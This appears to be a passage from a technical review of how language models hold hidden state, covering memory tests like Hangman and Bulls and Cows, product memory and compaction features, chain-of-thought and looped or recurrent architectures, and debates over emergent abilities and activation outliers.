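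The table gives the percentage of games passed, out of 50 for each combination of task, model and method. The first method gave the model only the visible conversation. The second also kept all its hidden reasoning. In the third, the model rewrote a short block of private notes on every turn, and the software added these notes to the next prompt.

| Task and method | gpt-oss 20B | gpt-oss 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
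|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Hangman, reasoning kept | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Hangman, private notes | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Diagnosis, conversation only | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Diagnosis, reasoning kept | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
| Diagnosis, private notes | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

When the models had only the conversation to work from, the larger one did better in all four comparisons, but the only large difference was on diagnosis, where gpt-oss went from passing 1 game to passing 13. Even those 13 passes don't show that the model chose an illness at the start, because a model can also pass by working out the most plausible illness from scratch in every branch. Storage mattered far more than size in Hangman, where the 20-billion-parameter model with notes passed 76 percent of games and the 235-billion-parameter model without them passed 12 percent. But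 notes were not always enough, since Qwen3 32B did poorly on diagnosis with every method. Without private memory, it often revealed the illness.

Models can also fail to use a secret they have written down. In an example from Mozer and colleagues, Gemini 3, in its thinking mode, chose 42 in its hidden reasoning for a guessing game. When the user guessed 42, the model replied "lower", although in this case its input included the earlier reasoning.

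Kocakir and Ugurdag tested ChatGPT Voice as the host in five games of Bulls and Cows on 26 November 2026. The host thinks of a five-digit number without repeated digits and, after each guess, reports how many digits are in the right place and how many occur elsewhere in the number. A program chose each guess at random from those of the 27,216 possible numbers that still fitted all the answers.

In every game, ChatGPT said that it had picked a number, but contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers ruled out every number except 73685. When the program guessed this number, ChatGPT reported that only two digits were in the right place. When asked for its number at the end, ChatGPT gave one that contradicted most of its answers in four of the games, and in the fifth it said it had forgotten.

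Kocakir and Ugurdag also simulated hosts that had not chosen a number. A host that ignored all its earlier answers contradicted itself by the fifth turn in 79 percent of games, and one that took them into account on 95 percent of turns still contradicted itself by then in 12 percent. The simulation that best matched ChatGPT took its earlier answers into account on only about 30 percent of turns, but this figure is very uncertain because it is based on five games.

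A host can also play perfectly without choosing a number. On each turn, it picks any number that fits all its earlier answers and replies as if that were the secret. In the simulations, games with this host took 5.92 guesses on average, the same as with an honest host. Consistent answers are therefore only weak evidence that a model kept one number in mind throughout the game, although contradictions are evidence that it didn't. If larger models become more consistent at these games, they may just be better at checking the transcript.

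### What products call memory

Most memory features in products store text. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, ChatGPT keeps "saved memories" about the user along with insights from earlier chats. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, writes notes, such as commands that worked and mistakes to avoid, in a MEMORY.md file. The software loads up to 200 lines or 25 KB of this file, whichever limit comes first, into the next session's context. Retrieval systems keep a larger collection of notes, search it for entries related to the current message and add those to the prompt.

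In all these cases, a new session begins with the model reading text. A different model could read the same notes but couldn't use the first model's KV cache, because keys and values work only with the weights that produced them. Retrieval doesn't help with hidden choices either, since it mostly preserves what someone has already said. Baldelli and colleagues tested four such systems, and none passed more than 14 percent of its Hangman games.

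Context compaction is harder to classify. It replaces earlier parts of a conversation with something shorter when the conversation approaches the maximum length. Anthropic's version summarises them. OpenAI's returns an encrypted item that carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" and that people aren't meant to interpret. OpenAI's guide also refers to the model producing a summary, which suggests that the item contains text. But *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes documentation that uses the word "latent" for what the item preserves, which could suggest activations, so the wording doesn't settle which it is.

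Whatever its format, a compacted item, unlike the KV cache, can't be rebuilt from the remaining text once developers drop the original messages. xAI's *Advanced API Usage* says they can safely drop them, and that a single item can stand in for the entire earlier conversation. If the software compacts a conversation repeatedly, each new item also depends on the last one, much like the updates of a recurrent state. But this loop runs outside the forward pass, and both small and large models can use it.

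### Weights that change during use

None of these features changes the model's weights. Kocakir and Ugurdag describe the weights of deployed assistants as shared by all users and read-only while the model is running. Developers do retrain their models, but when a model appears to learn during a conversation, that is normally because the text it is given has grown.

Jiajun Fan and colleagues built a research language model that can adjust its own weights after training. Downes (2026) discusses their November 2026 paper, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, in a piece with the same title. A central difficulty was working out which of 27 billion parameters to change. The researchers gave the model a damaged version of itself to repair, and according to Downes, performance after the repair improved with size.

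This is a research result rather than a product, and repairing known damage is an easier goal to define than learning something useful from a conversation. But unlike the KV cache, saved notes and compaction, a change to the weights could affect a later conversation even if its prompt contained nothing from the earlier one. The improvement with size also suggests that scale may affect how well a model uses a mechanism for changing weights, though adding parameters to an ordinary transformer doesn't create one.

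## What do written reasoning and built-in recurrence change?

When a model writes down an intermediate result, such as Stevie Wonder's name, the next forward pass receives it at the first layer, so every layer can use it. A chain of thought is therefore a kind of recurrence that runs through the text. Some newer designs build a loop into the network itself, and comparing them with ordinary transformers helps separate the effects of design from those of size.

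### What each written step adds

With T written steps, a transformer can carry out T computations in sequence instead of only as many as its depth allows, as *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) puts it. How much this helps depends on how fast T grows with the length of the input, n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out three cases:

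- If T grows as log n, the model can solve only problems that a computer could solve with a working memory proportional to log n. Under a standard conjecture, this still excludes graph connectivity, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem on which so few steps help.
- If T grows in proportion to n, the model can recognise every regular language. It can track the order of five cards, for example, by writing down the new order after each swap.
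- If T can grow as any fixed power of n, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

In the proof, a transformer imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine, including what it wrote and which way it moved. The model adds up the past movements to find the machine's current place on the tape, then uses attention to look up what the machine last wrote there, so it never stores the whole tape. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the chain has no length limit.

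The construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified normalisation, and it doesn't show that training would find the right weights. It can also take impractically many steps. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for graph connectivity takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the input length, or on the order of a million forward passes for an input of 1,000 tokens.

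Passing intermediate results through text also discards information. At the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the residual stream holds 4,096 16-bit numbers, or 65,536 bits, while a token carries at most 17 bits. If two continuations are about equally likely, the sampling program picks one, and the first layer of the next pass receives only that choice. The KV cache gives later passes more of what the model computed, but each layer's results are available only to layers at the same depth or higher. But a small error in the activations usually doesn't change which token is chosen, so the next pass starts from an embedding without that error.

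Mozer and colleagues accept that written reasoning gets around the depth limit, but consider it a poor solution for routine inferences. People settle on a meaning of "bank" without spelling it out to themselves. A model that writes down every such inference uses extra computation and fills its context window.

### Learning to use the loop

GPT-2 could already use its own written output as input, but a model has to learn what to write. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on grade-school word problems and tested it on GSM8K. It got 16.5 percent right when trained to give only the answer and 42.9 percent when trained to write out the steps first, with the same number of parameters.

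Size still matters after models learn to reason in writing. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several small reasoning models on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 22, 51 and 67 percent. But a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs scored only 36 percent, below the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. So parameter count predicts the benefit of written reasoning only among models with similar training.

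### Where else a loop can run

Mozer and colleagues classify recurrent transformers by the path of the loop and the number of input tokens per recurrence step. In depth recurrence, activity goes through the same layers again. In step recurrence, it moves from one position in the text to the next. Some designs combine both.

| Path of the loop | Many tokens per recurrence step | One token per step | Several steps per token |
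|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Looped transformers | No example found | No example found |
| Step | Block-recurrent transformers | Linear attention, Mamba, DeltaNet | DeltaProduct |
| Both | Recurrent memory transformers | Feedback transformers | Coconut |

Not all of these can track a state indefinitely. To follow an arbitrary update rule through a text of any length, a model has to make each finished state available to the layers that compute the next one. In a feedback transformer, the lower layers can read what the upper layers computed at earlier tokens, so the number of layers doesn't limit how many times the model can update the state. But this means training has to go through the text token by token. An ordinary transformer can train on a 4,096-token text in one pass, whereas a feedback transformer needs 4,096 rounds in sequence.

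### Running the same layers again

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a looped transformer with 3.5 billion parameters, called Huginn. Its computation has three parts:

e = P(x)

s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)), for i = 1 to r

p = C(s(r))

P is a group of two layers that converts the text x into e, R is a block of four layers that runs r times, and C is a group of two layers that produces the probabilities p. The starting state s(0) is random, and R receives e in every loop. With 32 loops, the model's eight layers perform 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer computations. During training, the number of loops varied at random around an average of about 32, so that users could choose the number later.

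Ouro, the model family from Zhu and colleagues, instead runs its entire stack four times. After each loop, a small added component called a gate estimates whether another loop would improve the prediction enough to be worth the computation.

Despite the loops, neither model can track a state indefinitely in its normal mode. All tokens go through each loop together, so the third loop at one token can use only what the first three loops computed at earlier tokens. Each update still moves the state to a deeper layer, so looping raises the number of updates the model can make but doesn't remove the limit.

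That extra height can be more useful than the same number of written steps, because a loop updates every position at once while a written step adds only one position. For this reason, log n loops are enough to solve graph connectivity, but log n written steps are not if the usual conjecture holds. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites this gap and a proof that looped transformers can carry out any deterministic chain-of-thought computation in as many loops as the chain has steps.

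One way to save memory in a looped model also creates a true path from deep layers to shallow ones. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), a standard implementation stores separate keys and values for each loop, so four loops need four times the cache. Zhu and colleagues kept only the last loop's entries while Ouro generated its answers, and its GSM8K score barely changed, from 78.92 to 78.85. With this change, the first loop at a new token could read what the last loop had computed at earlier tokens, but a benchmark score doesn't show whether the model uses this path to track a state.

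### Feeding back a vector instead of a word

Coconut, a design by Hao and colleagues, feeds the model's output back in as input, as chain of thought does, but without converting it into a token. The final hidden state at one position becomes the input embedding at the next. This carries the result of the last layer back to the first, so the model can keep updating a state for as long as it can insert these "continuous thoughts" between inputs.

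Hao and colleagues first trained the model on ordinary written solutions. In each later stage, they replaced one more written step with continuous thoughts, until the model reasoned entirely in vectors. On GSM8K, GPT-2 reached 34.1 percent this way, about twice its score without any reasoning but less than the 42.9 percent it reached with written steps, which took three times as many tokens. When they skipped the gradual stages, accuracy was only 14.4 percent, so the loop alone did not improve on answering without reasoning.

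On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require finding a path through a network of made-up categories, the model solved 97.0 percent with continuous thoughts and 77.5 percent with written ones. Hao and colleagues argue that a vector can represent several possible next steps at once. In one puzzle, the model gave its highest probability to one branch after the first thought (0.33) and to a different branch after the second (0.87).

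The paper's own controls weaken this explanation. With the same gradual training, the model scored 96.6 percent on ProsQA when meaningless pause tokens replaced the continuous thoughts, and 95.5 percent when nothing replaced them. Most of the gain on ProsQA must therefore come from the training schedule. GSM8K is better evidence for the loop, because the model scored only 24.1 percent with pause tokens, ten points less than with continuous thoughts.

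The method is also slow to train because each thought depends on the one before, so an example with six thoughts takes seven forward passes in sequence. The evidence comes from small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which reproduced Coconut and a related method, tested no model larger than a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.

### State that only looks recurrent

State-space and linear-attention layers carry information along the text in a state of fixed size, instead of a cache that grows with every token. In simplified form, they update it as

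S(t) = A(t) · S(t−1) + B(t)

where A(t) determines how the new token changes the old state and B(t) is what the token adds. This looks like exactly the rule that state tracking requires. But because the update is linear, two consecutive updates merge into one of the same form:

S(t+1) = [A(t+1) · A(t)] · S(t−1) + [A(t+1) · B(t) + B(t+1)]

Software can therefore merge the updates in a tree, as with the card swaps, and train on the whole text in parallel. This makes the layers practical to train but limits what they can compute. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that S4, Mamba and related designs stay within TC0, like an ordinary transformer of fixed depth. It also reports that S4 and Mamba perform poorly on state tracking in experiments.

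The reason is easiest to see when A(t) is diagonal, meaning it multiplies each number in the state separately. These multiplications give the same result in any order, but card swaps don't. In *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026) found the exact limit for these layers at finite precision. A single layer can't track any set of rearrangements whose order matters. A stack of k layers can do so only if the problem breaks down into k nested parts, each with operations whose order doesn't matter. Tracking rearrangements of three objects therefore takes two layers, four objects take three, and no number of layers is enough for five. Trained models often fail even at problems they could solve in principle.

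DeltaNet avoids this limit by using a matrix A(t) that mixes the numbers in the state. The original version could shrink the state along a chosen direction but not reverse it. Once designers allow reversal, one update can swap two cards, because a swap reverses the difference between two entries and leaves everything else unchanged. The layer can then follow swaps through a text of any length and still train in parallel. DeltaProduct applies several such updates per token, so it can also follow rearrangements that take more than one swap. Mozer and colleagues argue that any design that can train on the whole text in parallel is still limited in how it can update its state, so even these layers can't follow every possible rule.

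Blockwise recurrence is a compromise between parallel processing and token-by-token recurrence. A recurrent memory transformer reads a block of text in parallel, stores information from it in a few memory vectors and passes these to the next block as input. With blocks of 1,000 tokens, a text of 100,000 tokens takes 100 sequential rounds instead of 100,000. The model can carry state across any number of blocks, but the usual depth limit applies within each block. Mozer and colleagues consider this approach promising, especially if the blocks follow natural units such as sentences. They also suggest training the model as an ordinary transformer first and adding the recurrence later, which would avoid most of the slowdown in training.

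### What loops gain, and at what price

Looped models do well in comparisons with models of the same size. Geiping and colleagues trained a copy of their looped model that ran the middle block only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, the looped model solved 10.2 percent of GSM8K problems with written reasoning, while the copy solved 2.2 percent. The comparison matched parameters and data but not computation, and the looped model used nearly as much computation in training as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters would have.

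Zhu and colleagues used small synthetic tasks to find out what the extra computation improves. To measure stored knowledge, they trained models with 1 to 40 million parameters on invented biographies. The models stored about two bits per parameter with or without loops, so looping did not help them memorise more facts.

The test of how well models combine what they know used nested arithmetic expressions in which every result is reduced to its remainder after division by 23. The models had to answer immediately. The table shows their accuracy in percent on expressions of the maximum length. All the models except the first use about the same amount of computation per token.

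| Layers × loops | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 1 | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 12 × 1 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |
| 6 × 2 | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
| 3 × 4 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 2 × 6 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |

Three layers looped four times did far better on the longest expressions than twelve separate layers. A likely explanation is that an ordinary model has to learn the same arithmetic again at each depth where it needs it, while a looped model learns it once. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that sharing weights between the lower and upper layers let a small transformer combine facts that it otherwise couldn't.

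The advantage is less clear on ordinary text. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models in which 20 layers' worth of computation came from separate layers or from blocks repeated two, four or eight times. They fitted a version of the standard loss law in which the number of parameters becomes

N_once + r^φ · N_rec

where N_once counts the parameters that run once, N_rec those in the repeated block, and r the number of loops. If φ were 1, a repeated block would be as good as r separate blocks, and if it were 0, repetition would add nothing. They measured 0.46, so running a block four times is worth about 1.9 separate blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters matched an ordinary one with 580 million, but cost as much to train as one with a billion.

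The value of φ depends on how the looped model is designed and trained. It rose to 0.65 when Schwethelm and colleagues gave the loop two parallel residual streams, and fell to 0.38 when they saved computation by training only on the later loops. At matched computation, they found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models on mathematical word problems or simple reasoning tasks, though these tasks may have been too hard for models of this size.

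Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) made a larger comparison at Meta in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*. They trained a looped mixture-of-experts model with 1.3 billion parameters and an ordinary one with 2.9 billion on trillions of tokens, using the same total computation for each. GSM8K and BBH test reasoning, TriviaQA tests factual knowledge, and all scores are percentages.

| Model | Loops | Computation per token | GSM8K | BBH | TriviaQA |
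|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2.9B | none | 1.0 | 42.9 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Looped, 1.3B | 1 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 18.6 | 18.2 |
| Looped, 1.3B | 2 | 0.8 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 24.1 |
| Looped, 1.3B | 3 | 1.1 | 41.0 | 30.1 | 25.6 |
| Looped, 1.3B | 4 | 1.5 | 41.5 | 31.5 | 27.1 |
| Looped, 1.3B | 5 | 1.8 | 41.2 | 31.8 | 27.0 |

With three or more loops, the smaller model roughly matched the larger one on reasoning but remained more than 12 points behind on trivia. This agrees with the synthetic experiments, in which knowledge depended on parameter count and reasoning improved with repeated computation.

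### How far more loops help

The table also shows how quickly the gains level off. Chen and colleagues fitted a law in which each loop adds fewer effective parameters than the one before, and the total has a limit. Using models with up to eight loops, they predicted the loss at 16 loops with an average error of 0.009 nats, compared with 0.031 for a power law like Schwethelm and colleagues'. The limit was higher for mixture-of-experts models, perhaps because they can send a token to different experts in each loop and so use more of the model's parameters.

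*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) found that accuracy grew with the logarithm of depth when a four-layer model looped through its layers up to 12 times, so each doubling of the loops added about the same number of points. On simple reasoning tasks, doubling depth by looping gained 1.19 times as much as doubling it by adding separate layers. *Parcae* (2026), whose looped models matched ordinary ones up to twice their size, reports that the benefit of running extra loops after training levels off, unlike logarithmic growth.

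Running more loops than a model was trained with can lower its accuracy. The 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro scored 41.2, 60.4, 66.7 and 67.5 percent on the knowledge test MMLU with one, two, three and four loops, but 64.5 percent with eight. Zhu and colleagues first trained with eight loops, but cut the number to four because the loss kept jumping.

It's also unclear whether loops do what written reasoning does. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) examined Huginn on arithmetic and found little evidence that the loops hold a sequence of intermediate results, although its methods could have missed such a sequence. The model did much better on GSM8K when it could also write out its steps.

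### A change of design or a change of size

Some released models use recurrent designs. Raschka's catalogue includes Ouro (2.6 billion parameters), the recurrent xLSTM (7 billion) and Kimi Linear (48 billion), which is named after linear attention. *LLMs are complicated now* (Barber, 2026) lists linear attention among the many variants that modern models combine. Mozer and colleagues cite work in which mixing a form of DeltaNet with ordinary transformer blocks was more powerful than either alone. Such hybrids carry a state forward through the text, but they don't send results from deep layers back to the first layer.

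Frontier developers disclose much less about their designs. OpenAI has said that its current models are at most twice as deep as GPT-4. That is hard to reconcile with dozens of loops through a large stack of layers, though it would allow a few loops through a shorter one. The statement covers only OpenAI's models.

Looping, or running the same layers repeatedly, can increase depth far more than making models larger has. If depth rose with active parameters at the rate Sheffield and colleagues found across open models, going from 8 layers to 132 would take nearly 50,000 times as many active parameters. Geiping and colleagues achieved the same increase by repeating four layers.

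But a loop in the design doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Geiping and colleagues' first large training run failed because the model produced the same hidden state for every token. In the second, the model learned to ignore the previous loop's output, so it predicted text equally well with one loop or 32. A model of the same size began to improve with more loops only after the researchers changed the normalisation and lowered the learning rate.

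## When an ability appears suddenly, has the inside reorganised?

Geiping and colleagues' model began to use its loops without getting larger, but most of the debate about sudden abilities has been about model size. Scores on some tests stay near chance as models grow and then rise steeply, which looks as if something inside the larger models has changed.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. A standard example is three-digit addition, which Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) cite in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 percent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent.

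Another example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the architecture might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the change of architecture they had proposed. Wei and colleagues also stress that better training data can lower such thresholds.

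This definition concerns only behaviour. *Large Language Models and Emergence* uses a stricter one from the study of complex systems, in which emergence means that a system's parts become organised so that a simpler description can predict its behaviour. For example, engineers can use water's pressure and density to predict how it flows, without tracking any molecules. For a language model, the equivalent would be a few internal variables that explain an ability without reference to the individual weights.

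The stricter definition doesn't require a sudden change. For example, the triangle of probabilities in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* is a simple internal description that sharpened gradually. A program may fail until someone adds its last missing piece and then work perfectly, but *Large Language Models and Emergence* does not count that jump as emergence.

### How steady improvement can look like a jump

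Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, so that the probability of getting one token right is

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. If an answer counts only when all L of its tokens are right, and errors are independent, then

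accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^L

For a 20-token answer, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.98 | 0.4 | 67% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the share of perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the rise look even more abrupt. With 100 questions, a model at 0.70 would most likely get none right and so seem to lack the ability.

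Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jumps turned into smooth curves. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also looked at the sudden abilities that Wei had catalogued on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 percent appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first.

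The formula is an approximation, because errors within an answer aren't independent. The argument also shows only that a score can jump without a sudden change in the model. A rise in accuracy per token from 0.90 to 0.98 could still come from a new circuit, such as one that carries digits correctly. Schaeffer and colleagues say that they don't rule out emergent abilities in large models.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

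Counting wrong tokens has problems of its own. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. An answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that this kind of scoring barely distinguished easy questions from hard ones on a word-unscrambling test.

The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues used for multiple-choice questions, can also mislead. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, so lower is better. On a question with four options, a model that gives 100 percent to one option at random scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25 percent always scores 0.75. Neither model's probabilities carry any information about which answer is correct. *Understanding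 Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that an improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 is therefore not progress on the task.

Some jumps persist with smoother metrics. Wei and colleagues had already noted that a lack of partial credit can't explain every jump, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. Berti and colleagues report that partial-credit scores also rose sharply on modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. The translation result is weaker evidence than it seems, because BLEU, the usual score for translations, is highly nonlinear. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, small changes in the error rate per token changed it sharply.

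*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* is more informative because it tracked models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters throughout training. On MMLU and several other benchmarks, scores stayed near chance until the pretraining loss fell below a threshold, and then rose. On MMLU and a similar Chinese test, the rise also appeared with two continuous metrics. Models of different sizes scored about the same at the same loss. A smaller model could therefore cross the threshold by training for longer, provided its loss could fall that far.

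Berti and colleagues also describe work by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. If the biographies made up too small a share, a model memorised almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Memorisation began abruptly as the share or the model's size increased. This jump is real, because it appears in the loss on the biographies, which is a continuous measure. But Gu and colleagues explain it by how a model divides its limited capacity between the two kinds of text, and a model can start using capacity for biographies without a new way of storing facts.

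Sun and Wang, by contrast, found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks when they analysed thousands of public models together. Their curves were continuous, though some went down as well as up. This result doesn't rule out jumps within a model family, because pooling the families would blur the threshold if it occurs at a different size in each one.

### Training the same model 200 times

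Nearly all scaling curves use one trained model per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes, changing only the random seed between models of the same size. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers.

At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful models and the average accuracy grew gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

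Suppose the chance of success is 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent at four successive sizes. On an ordinary scaling curve, with one model per size, the most likely result is two failures followed by two successes. A researcher would see a threshold between the second and third sizes, even though the chance of success rises by the same 20 points at each step.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure, so individual models did either learn the skill or fail to learn it. The skill also required a minimum size. Successful models first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer when depth was fixed, and models with one layer never succeeded, however wide. Most models succeeded only at sizes well above this minimum.

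Repeating full training runs is too expensive for larger models, so Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the output matrix 80 times and trained each version on news mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10 percent of the text, the 0.5B models' scores fell into two groups, one near zero and one at or above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The 1.5B models consistently scored around that level or higher. The two groups differed mainly in whether a model had learned to reply with one of the listed options, which means that much of this "sudden ability" was learning the answer format.

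A third experiment comes closest to showing that size changes the method a model uses. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary verb, or move the main clause's auxiliary verb. Only the second is correct for a sentence such as "My unicorn that doesn't sleep does move". On sentences where the rules give different questions, three-layer models scored around 70 percent, which means they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100 percent and a few scored zero, so nearly all consistently followed one of the rules.

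The additional layers apparently let the models learn a systematic rule, and chance decided which. However, Zhao and colleagues inferred the rules from the answers and didn't look for the circuits behind them. The models are also very small. Havlík cites a finding that changing a single initial weight by about 10^−10 can affect a network as much as redrawing all of them, which suggests that larger models could be just as sensitive to chance. Nobody has tested this by training a frontier model 200 times.

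### A sudden change during training

The formation of induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, is the best documented sudden change inside a language model. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked 34 transformers through training. Early on, every model with more than one layer went through a short period in which induction heads formed and the model became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The paper measured this ability by subtracting the loss on the 50th token from the loss on the 500th. The change also produced a visible bump in the training loss.

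Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to change when induction heads could form, and the improvement in the models' use of earlier text shifted with them. In small models, removing the heads removed much of the benefit the models got from earlier text. For large models, the evidence that induction heads cause most of this benefit is only correlational.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) later showed the change in more detail in a small network that had to pick the right label from two in its prompt. The network first learned to choose between them at random, then abruptly reached 99.99 percent accuracy as induction heads formed in its second layer. Early in training, heads in the first layer had contributed directly to the answer. By the end, the network had switched to a different method, and cutting those heads' direct connection to the output lowered accuracy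 by only 0.01 percentage points.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a small transformer's training to 19 numbers. Three of these grew much larger than the others, and together they make up an induction head. When the researchers allowed only those three to change, the loss dropped in much the same way, and slightly sooner. Tracking three numbers instead of all the weights gives the kind of simpler description that *Large Language Models and Emergence* requires, at least for this artificial task.

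All of this happened during training, in models of fixed size. Most of the Pythia models that Tigges and colleagues followed formed induction heads equally early, so comparing the fully trained models would show no jump. The only size threshold for induction heads is the step from one layer to two.

### Outliers at 6.7 billion parameters

The best-known report of an internal change at a particular model size came from work on compression. To save memory, engineers often convert a model's numbers from 16 bits to 8. A simple method divides the range from zero to the largest value into 127 steps. If the largest value is 3, each step is about 0.02. If it is 60, each step is about 0.47, and anything smaller than 0.24 rounds to zero.

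Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found in *LLM.int8()* that compressing models by rounding their weights and activations to 8-bit integers failed in larger models. At 13 billion parameters, it raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, which made the model worse than a compressed one half its size. The cause was a few dimensions in the residual stream with values up to 20 times as large as those in the others. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with these outliers rose from 65 to 100 percent, and the share of token positions with them rose from 35 to 75 percent.

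Setting these outlier dimensions (at most seven) to zero increased perplexity by 600 to 1,000 percent, while zeroing seven random dimensions increased it by about 0.1 percent. This internal structure therefore had a large causal effect, and it seemed to spread through the whole network at a certain model size.

But when Dettmers and colleagues plotted the outliers against perplexity instead of size, the sudden shift became a smooth curve. The number of outlier dimensions rose consistently as perplexity fell, but not as size increased. The models on either side of the apparent threshold were EleutherAI's GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and a Meta model with 6.7 billion, so they differed in much more than size.

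Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) then tested training choices directly in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*. They trained 6-billion-parameter models with the same architecture and varied settings such as weight decay, which penalises large weights. Nearly all versions performed about equally well before they were converted to 8 bits. Conversion reduced benchmark performance by 1.36 percent with weak weight decay and by 0.09 percent with stronger weight decay. The 16-bit number format used in training also affected the size of the drop. With the best settings, converting a 52-billion-parameter model reduced its performance by only about a quarter of a percent.

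Damage from compression is an indirect sign of outliers, and *Beyond Outliers* (2025) found that common measures of outliers don't predict that damage well across training methods. But more direct measurements support the same conclusion. In *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), a model with only 125 million parameters had activations as large as 340. Letting its attention heads switch off reduced the maximum to about 36, with slightly better perplexity. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) kept outliers low at 7 billion parameters with a modified layer design that matched the loss of the standard one.

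Large outliers are therefore neither limited to large models nor necessary for them. A single extreme value in a small model is different from outliers in every layer, so size may still make the latter more likely under some training settings. But a model can depend heavily on an internal structure that an equally capable model never develops.

### Two inferences that fail

A jump in a score doesn't by itself show that a new structure has formed. Strict scoring can make steady progress look like a jump, and so can chance variation in a single training run. A real jump can come from a change in how the model uses its capacity. Even when a new structure does appear at a larger size, as the outliers seemed to, the cause may be how the developers trained the model rather than its size.

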